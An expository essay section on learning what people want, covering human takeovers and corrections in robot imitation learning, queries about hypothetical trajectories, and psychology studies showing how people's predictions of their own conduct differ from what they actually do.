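Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, looked for regularities in people's labelling errors. They had 34 people use a steering wheel to correct a simulated car on its way to an orange ball. The steering had no effect on the car because the 12 drives were recordings, designed to look like those of a partly trained learner. For comparison, a path-planning program supplied the right command at every moment.

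Some people turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and some turned it too early or too late. These habits were consistent enough for a neural network to learn. The network summarised each person's style and used the summary to adjust their labels, which improved the labels by 63% on a drive it hadn't trained on. The summaries correlated strongly with how far people over- or under-corrected and with how early or late they were (about 0.7 for each). They didn't correlate significantly with driving or video game experience, so a learner probably couldn't predict a person's style by asking about their background.

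This fits the earlier calculation, in which consistently wrong answers were as informative as faithful ones when the pattern was known. Learning the pattern, though, requires practice tasks with known right answers. Schrum and colleagues define the right answer as the efficient route and acknowledge that some drivers might prefer a scenic one. Their method would treat that preference as an error and correct it, which would remove what inverse reinforcement learning is meant to find. Comparing a person's labels with their own driving, as Laskey and colleagues did with the robot arm, would be better for that purpose. Schrum and colleagues also left for later work whether a robot learns better from the adjusted labels.

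### Taking over the controls

A later remedy lets the person act. Schrum and colleagues describe HG-DAgger, a 2019 method by Kelly and others in which the demonstrator watches the learner and decides when to take control. The commands then take effect, so the demonstrator can see whether a turn has gone too far and adjust. The commuter could ride in a simulated car driven by the learner and take the wheel when a van drove onto the bridge. The learner would observe how she responds to the van without asking her to describe it.

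Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, used takeovers in the LeHome Challenge, a clothes-folding competition for two-armed robots. His entry came first of 62 in simulation and second in the final on physical robots. For the final, he let the robot fold a garment until it started to fail. He then took over using a second pair of arms whose movements the robot copied, repaired the fold and handed back control. While the robot worked alone, the second pair followed its movements, so he could take over without causing a jerk. He compares the approach to DAgger and to HIL-SERL, a 2025 method by Luo and others that also learns from live human corrections.

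The organisers supplied 500 demonstrations, but these showed only clean folds. Larchenko added 471 episodes with takeovers, which taught the robot how to recover. He didn't give every moment in them the same weight:

- **Human corrections** counted most.
- **The robot's own actions** counted less when no takeover was near.
- **The five seconds before a takeover** counted less and less, falling to zero at the takeover itself, so that the robot wouldn't copy the moves that had caused the problem.

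This scheme treats a takeover as both a demonstration and a judgement that the robot had just done something wrong. The five-second window is a guess about how long mistakes take to become obvious. If a bad grasp ruined the fold ten seconds later, the grasp would fall outside the window and the robot would still learn it.

Larchenko calls takeovers on the physical robot one of the project's most useful tools. But his report is an engineering account with few controlled comparisons, so it can't show how much the takeovers contributed to the result.

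He also built a version for the simulator that came closer to an active query. The system predicted the robot's chance of success during each attempt and saved the state when a promising attempt suddenly went wrong. He could then load that state and repair the garment himself. This version helped little because handling cloth through the simulator was difficult, and by the time the tool worked, the robot folded better than he could. A person placed in an unvisited state can show what they would normally do only if the controls allow it.

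Takeovers also bias the data, because the person chooses which states to answer in. A cautious person steps in early, so the learner gets no answers for the states that would have come later. The drone's pilot could take over or force a landing to prevent a crash, so the data covered only what Ross and colleagues call a "safe" region. DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays inside that region. If the drone leaves the region anyway, it has no examples of what to do when it is about to hit a tree.

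Schrum and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Spencer and others that learns both from takeovers and from the moments when nobody intervenes. Those moments are ambiguous too, because a person who leaves the robot alone may approve of what it is doing, may have missed a mistake, or may expect the robot to recover. If the commuter lets the car reverse off the bridge, the learner can't tell whether she would have reversed or was too slow to take the wheel.

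A person may also spend too much time on dramatic failures. Larchenko concentrated on the hardest starting positions, but those in the final were mostly easier than he had expected. He suspects he would have scored higher by practising clean folds from easy positions instead.

Finally, people may act differently when they take over. Larchenko's corrections were slower than his ordinary demonstrations, and episodes with takeovers lasted about twice as long as the organisers' demonstrations. He sped up the recordings so that the robot would learn a consistent pace. A reward inferred from the original recordings might favour moving slowly, when he was slow only because he was being careful with an unfamiliar device.

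### Judging behaviour that never happened

If a learner asks for judgements, the person doesn't have to control anything. ReQueST, the method that asks a user to judge invented trajectories, looks for four kinds. Reddy and colleagues give an example of each from a car-racing game:

| What the learner looks for | Why it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour whose reward it is least sure of | The answer is likely to change its predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
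| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | It may wrongly think that something bad is good | The car drives along the road and takes a bend |
| Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | Unsafe examples are rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Behaviour unlike anything already labelled | Its estimates of its own uncertainty may be poor at first | The car stays still |

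To measure uncertainty, the learner trains four neural networks on the same labels from different random starting points and looks for trajectories on which the networks' outputs differ.

The second kind of question exposed a mistake in a simple navigation task. The first demonstrations started in one corner and moved up and to the right until they reached a goal. The learner assigned even higher reward to going further in that direction, so its highest-scoring trajectories ended beyond the goal. The user marked them as neutral, and later highest-scoring trajectories stayed inside the goal.

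The same task tested whether the method could learn about a danger without meeting it. The agent started far from a trap during training, but in the test it started near the trap and had to go round it. With ReQueST, the learner recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap. Learners limited to queries about behaviour they had carried out in the training environment didn't learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

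ReQueST had this advantage only when the test started in a different place from the training. Otherwise, learners that asked about real behaviour did as well or better. Invented questions are therefore most useful when the machine will face situations that its training didn't include.

The most useful kind of question depended on the task. In the navigation task, performance fell only when the learner stopped asking about uncertain behaviour. In the car-racing game, it fell most without the questions about low-reward behaviour, which supplied otherwise missing examples of leaving the road.

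Reddy and colleagues used programs that knew the right labels in place of human participants, so their results show which judgements are useful but not whether people can give them. This limitation matters most for the stranger trajectories, which a program can label even if a person could not understand them.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested the method with real people, on a task where an agent collects objects in a 3D world. People first explored this world for 160 hours in total while avoiding unsafe behaviour, and the learner used recordings of this to build a simulator. It then generated hypothetical trajectories, and people spent ten hours rating them with reward sketches, which are curves showing how well the agent is doing at each moment. The resulting agent was competent, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents than ordinary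 reinforcement learning. The people exploring caused almost all of these incidents by mistake.

Human judgements were therefore good enough to train an agent on this task. They took only 6% of the human time, but they depended on the much longer period of exploration. A simulator built from careful behaviour has few examples of what happens when things go wrong, so it may be least realistic where the judgements matter most. The experiment measured how safely the agent behaved, but not whether the people would have acted as their ratings implied.

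Judging behaviour also takes less effort than demonstrating or correcting it. Schrum and colleagues cite earlier studies in which DAgger's heavy workload tired demonstrators and led to poor results. At the speeds Cakmak and Thomaz measured with the robot Simon, a person could answer eight yes-or-no questions in the time one demonstration takes. Those answers provide at most eight bits of information, so a demonstration is the better use of a person's time if it provides more.

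A demonstration is also better if the learner needs to predict what the person would do. If the commuter marks both reversing and standing firm as acceptable, the learner still doesn't know which she would do.

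## Studies of how well people predict their own conduct

The learner could ask the commuter to predict whether she would reverse or stand firm. Psychologists have collected predictions like this and staged the same situations to see what people do. Participants in these studies lose no money if they predict wrongly, whereas the replies people give in laboratory games affect what they are paid. The situations are also more upsetting than an unfair split of a euro.

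### Refusing an interviewer's question

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a man interviewing them for a job as a research assistant. He asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The women wrote down how they would react.

Woodzicka and LaFrance then advertised such a job and filmed interviews with 50 women who believed it was real. Half of them, chosen at random, heard the three harassing questions among ordinary ones. The other half heard questions that were equally surprising but not harassing, such as whether people find them morbid.

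| Response to the harassing questions | Imagined (197 women) | Actual (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Leave the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Tell him off or say it is none of his business | 12% | 0% |
| Ask politely why he wants to know, or call the question irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Simply answer | 32% | 52% |

Most of the applicants who asked why did so only at the end, when the interviewer invited questions.

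The two groups came from different samples, and the applicants were three years older on average. But if 68% of applicants were inclined to refuse, the chance that none of the 25 would refuse is less than one in a trillion. The instructions had told the women making predictions to write how they would react, not how they should, but that wasn't enough to make their answers accurate.

The women seem to have expected more anger and less fear than the interview produced. Of those who imagined the interview, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% afraid. Of those who went through it, 16% reported anger and 40% some fear. Rating a list of moods may have prompted some applicants to mention mild fear, but the applicants who heard the harmless questions rated the same list and were less afraid. Among the harassed applicants, those who were more afraid confronted the interviewer less, while anger made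 no detectable difference.

A learner that treated refusing as a single choice, with β = 1, would infer from the predictions that refusing is worth about 0.75 points more than answering. The applicants' conduct implies that answering is worth more, by 1.8 points even if their true refusal rate was 14%, about the highest that fits the data.

It isn't obvious which inference the learner should use. An applicant who refused could have lost the job, while the women who only imagined the interview faced no such risk. If the learner is advising applicants, it shouldn't ignore that risk. But if fear stops women from doing what they would rather do, the imagined answers may better reflect their wishes. Choosing between these inferences requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

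### Witnessing a racist comment

In *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (2009), Kawakami and others had some participants experience a racist incident, while others read about or watched it and predicted their reactions. In York University's announcement of the results, Kawakami says that people's responses were "much more muted" than they expected. But nobody asked the witnesses to confront the speaker, as National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* points out. Their silence doesn't show what they would have said if someone had asked for their opinion.

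The British Psychological Society suggests that people may predict their behaviour from their conscious attitudes but act on unconscious ones. If so, a more detailed question wouldn't help, because people can't report attitudes they don't know they have. The Yale Daily News reported another explanation, from the psychologists Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie. They proposed that emotions depend on the role a person has in mind, and that people who read about or watched the incident may have been thinking of themselves as egalitarians. If they are right, a learner could get a better answer by evoking the right role. The commuter might answer differently when thinking as someone late for work than as a considerate driver.

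Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019), in *Confronting intergroup bias*, review research on targets and witnesses of prejudice and conclude that people often overestimate how much it will affect them. But the job applicants were more afraid than the other women had expected to be. A learner therefore can't correct people's predictions by assuming that real emotions are always weaker, or always stronger, than imagined ones.

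### Paying to spare someone pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer would receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken or prevent it, and a random multiplier could turn whatever they kept into as much as £200. They met the volunteer, felt a mild sample shock and then watched recordings of the volunteer's hand that they believed were live video. The analysis left out four people who doubted the set-up.

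Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep an average of £1.53, while the people making real choices kept £12.52. Asking people about others instead of themselves didn't produce the right answer either. FeldmanHall and colleagues had asked 88 people to predict how others would behave, and 74% expected people to inflict less harm when the choice was real.

Part of the gap may come from the form of the question. The written version asked people whether they would keep the £20 or spend it to stop all the shocks. The reported average and spread match what would result if two people kept all the money and 24 kept none. The people making real choices spent about £7.50 on average, but the written question didn't offer the option of spending only part of the money.

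A second experiment used three more detailed imagined versions. One was a longer text, and another had people make the 20 choices one by one on a computer. In the third, people also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, so only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money with each increase in detail, and the last group's choices were not detectably different from the real ones. With only 15 people in that group, the experiment could have missed a difference of about £3.

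Missing detail in the short description, about both the scene and the available choices, seems to explain the original gap better than real money or a wish to look good. FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the temptation of real money, but the last group kept about as much with no money in front of them. A wish to look good doesn't explain the gap well either, since people who had just met the volunteer had more reason to appear kind.

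### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version of the trolley problem. Each of 192 students saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to a shock machine. After 20 seconds the five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never actually delivered a shock. Another 83 students read about this situation and said whether they would press the button.

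Of the students who faced the mice, 16% didn't press the button, while 34% of those who imagined the situation said they wouldn't. Most students in both groups chose to press, but a learner with β = 1 would infer from the imagined answers that pressing is worth 0.7 points more than not pressing, and from the real choices that it is worth 1.7 points more.

All the students had also rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save several in ten standard dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said about imagined mice but did not detectably predict what they did with real mice. The ratings did predict how quickly students pressed the button, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

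Four published commentaries followed, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to them all in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* Evans and Brandt showed that the ratings weren't linked significantly more strongly to the imagined choice than to the real one. Bostyn and Roets agree that the study was too small to test this difference. The timing also makes the comparison less clear. The group that imagined the choice answered straight after the ten dilemmas, when they may have wanted to be consistent, while the group that faced the mice did so one or two weeks later.

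Plunkett and Greene (2019) agree that hypothetical judgements can't replace the study of real decisions. But when they combined each student's ratings for sacrificing one person and for not acting, they found a borderline link between the combined score and the student's real choice. Bostyn and Roets object that Plunkett and Greene assume the two ratings have equal influence, and argue that any such link is too small to be useful.

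Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that earlier experiments, including their own, had already staged real trolley problems. Bostyn and Roets reply that those experiments took away a benefit, such as meals for children, rather than harming a victim in the room. Colman and colleagues also criticise the deception. The students were on average 55% sure that no shock would come, so many of them may have thought they were facing a test instead of a real choice, but excluding the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

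Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend hypothetical dilemmas as a way to study how people judge others, whether or not the answers predict behaviour. The difference between judging and predicting conduct matters for queries because the ten ratings were judgements of what is appropriate, so their failure to predict the real choice is evidence against using judgements to predict conduct. Only the 83 students who imagined the mice predicted their own conduct, and none of them later faced the real choice.

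*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, suggests that the real situation may have made students readier to press without changing how they reasoned, which would be a response bias. If the shift were the same for everyone, a learner could correct for it by adding one point to the value of pressing. But such a shift would leave the order of the students unchanged, so the ratings should still predict who pressed. The study didn't detect such a link, although Bostyn and Roets calculate that it had at least a 97% chance of finding one as strong as the link between the ratings and the imagined choice. This is some evidence against a uniform shift, but the estimate for the imagined choice comes from only 83 students, and the true link may be weaker.

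### The same choice with people

Bostyn and others have since replaced the mice with people who received real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. According to the abstract, participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" what they did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. The hypothetical dilemmas involved quite different situations, such as bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten, so a close match would have been surprising.

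After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally. Bostyn writes that the first decision gave no information about the second. This is possible even though two-thirds of people repeated their choice, because one option may have been much more popular. If 79% of people chose it each time, and the two choices were unrelated, about a third would switch.

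The second choice was a different situation because some volunteers had already received a shock. A learner whose states record only who is wired to the machine would treat people's changes of choice as inconsistency and infer that they hardly cared who got the shock. If its states also recorded who had already been shocked, it could infer their concern for fairness.

Participants also gave reasons that don't appear in the standard dilemmas. One thought that the pair had each other for company, while the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Another didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim. People who read a one-paragraph dilemma may not think of these reasons, and a learner that offers a fixed list may never learn about them.

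### What a realistic simulation could cure

These studies suggest several ways the commuter's prediction could go wrong. The learner would avoid some of these errors by putting her in a simulator and watching what she did.

| Source of error | Example at the bridge | Would a realistic simulator help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged emotion | She forgets how frightened she would be | Only if the simulator frightens her |
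| Missing detail | She doesn't think of the queue behind her | Yes, if the simulator includes the queue |
| Wish to look good | She says she would reverse because it sounds considerate | Not much, if she knows someone is watching |
| Difficulty in reasoning about events that haven't happened | She pictures the usual patient van driver | Yes, because the van is already on the bridge |

The psychologist George Loewenstein calls the first problem the hot–cold empathy gap. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) describes it as a failure to predict how one's emotional state will affect one's preferences and behaviour. Someone who is calm, or "cold", misjudges what she will do when she is "hot". A simulator may startle the commuter, but she will still know that the van can't hurt her. The job applicants' fear would be even harder to reproduce, because it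 may have depended on believing that a real job was at stake.

Missing detail is easier to supply, and FeldmanHall and colleagues' second experiment is the best evidence that supplying it works. Bostyn and colleagues cite some further support from studies in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in virtual reality than in a written dilemma. Responses to the imagined and real mice differed in the same direction. However, designers can include only the details they know about. If nobody realises that the commuter worries about the child in her back seat, the designer will leave the child out of the simulator.

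Wanting to look good can affect what people do as well as what they say. The commuter might reverse politely in the simulator because an experimenter is watching, then refuse to reverse on an ordinary morning. Privacy, such as letting her answer anonymously, would help more than realism. Bostyn and colleagues mention wanting to look good as a possible reason that imagined and real choices differ, but their study didn't test it.

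The last difficulty is that an event can carry information about its cause. If a van is on the bridge, its driver is not someone who waits, and he may also be unwilling to reverse. The commuter can easily miss this when the encounter is only a possibility. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, studied a similar problem in which people named a price for a company of unknown value. The owner would sell only if the price was at least as high as that value, so buyers had to work out what a sale would imply about the value. In another version, buyers named one price for two companies whose values they knew. The calculation was essentially the same, but more people found the best price when nothing was uncertain.

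Uncertainty itself therefore seems to make such reasoning harder. This is the only error in the table that a learner might reduce just by rewording the question. It could tell the commuter that a van has driven onto the bridge and ask what she does now, instead of asking what she would do if one did.

### Correcting answers without a simulator

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they do pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and others, 2005) combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, although a few ratios were much higher. People's answers about payments are therefore often roughly right, and more accurate than the studies of harassment and electric shocks might suggest. But most people have a lot of practice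 in deciding what to pay for things, and their answers may not be as accurate for situations they have never faced, such as the commuter meeting a van halfway across a bridge.

One way to correct for the bias is to warn people about it before they answer. Cummings and Taylor (1999), in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, found that after such a warning, hypothetical votes on donating to a cause matched votes with real money. Later tests of warnings have given mixed results. Other researchers ask people how sure they are and count only the confident answers. The women in the harassment study weren't asked how sure they were, and if they were confident that they would refuse, this method would not have helped much.

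A learner could also rely on differences between answers instead of the answers themselves. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, people imagined trading painful shocks for money. They gave up money to reduce the shocks in 46% of trials when the shocks were for someone else and 37% when they were for themselves. Earlier research found the same effect, so the imagined choices preserved the difference between the two cases even if neither percentage was accurate.

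Differences between imagined cases aren't always reliable, though. Gold and colleagues set a trolley problem in a small game show and asked whether someone should press a button. When they staged the show, more people thought a player should press it than thought an audience member should. When people only imagined the same show, the pattern was reversed. An outlandish story about a runaway train gave a difference in the same direction as the staged show. A more realistic description can therefore be a worse guide than an unrealistic one, at least for judgements about what someone should do.

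### Whether there is an answer to report

All these corrections assume that the commuter has an answer but reports it badly. Psychologists such as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct a preference when asked, instead of consulting one they already hold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar view. If so, the commuter may have no settled preference about meeting a van until she faces one or somebody asks.

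The effects of wording support this. In one of the laboratory games, people would accept a much smaller share when the experimenters asked about specific offers instead of a minimum. If people were reporting a stored preference, the form of the question shouldn't matter so much. FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants also gave different answers as the description became more detailed, though the details might have helped them predict a preference they already had.

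*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* favours a theory that allows for more stable preferences. It holds that people compare how much the options are worth to them but perceive those values with some random variation, and that the situation can also bias them towards acting or holding back. Their answers therefore vary between occasions even though the underlying values stay much the same. A learner could in principle estimate those values separately from the bias, but there may be no common values to estimate if people construct their preferences afresh each time.

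Even without a settled preference, the commuter can still have some probability of reversing. It might be 70%, depending on her mood and the length of the queue. An accurate answer would then be a probability, because "I would reverse" leaves out how easily she might do something else. The learner could vary the details of the question and use the spread of her answers as a rough guide to how unsettled she is.

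Asking a driver what she would do can also change what she later does. If she has never thought about meeting a van, the question may lead her to choose a response, which she then remembers and carries out. Her answer would match her behavior, but the wording of the question might have helped to produce that answer. The learner could test for this by questioning a randomly chosen half of a group of drivers, then putting all of them in the simulator. If the two halves behaved differently, the question had influenced what the drivers did.
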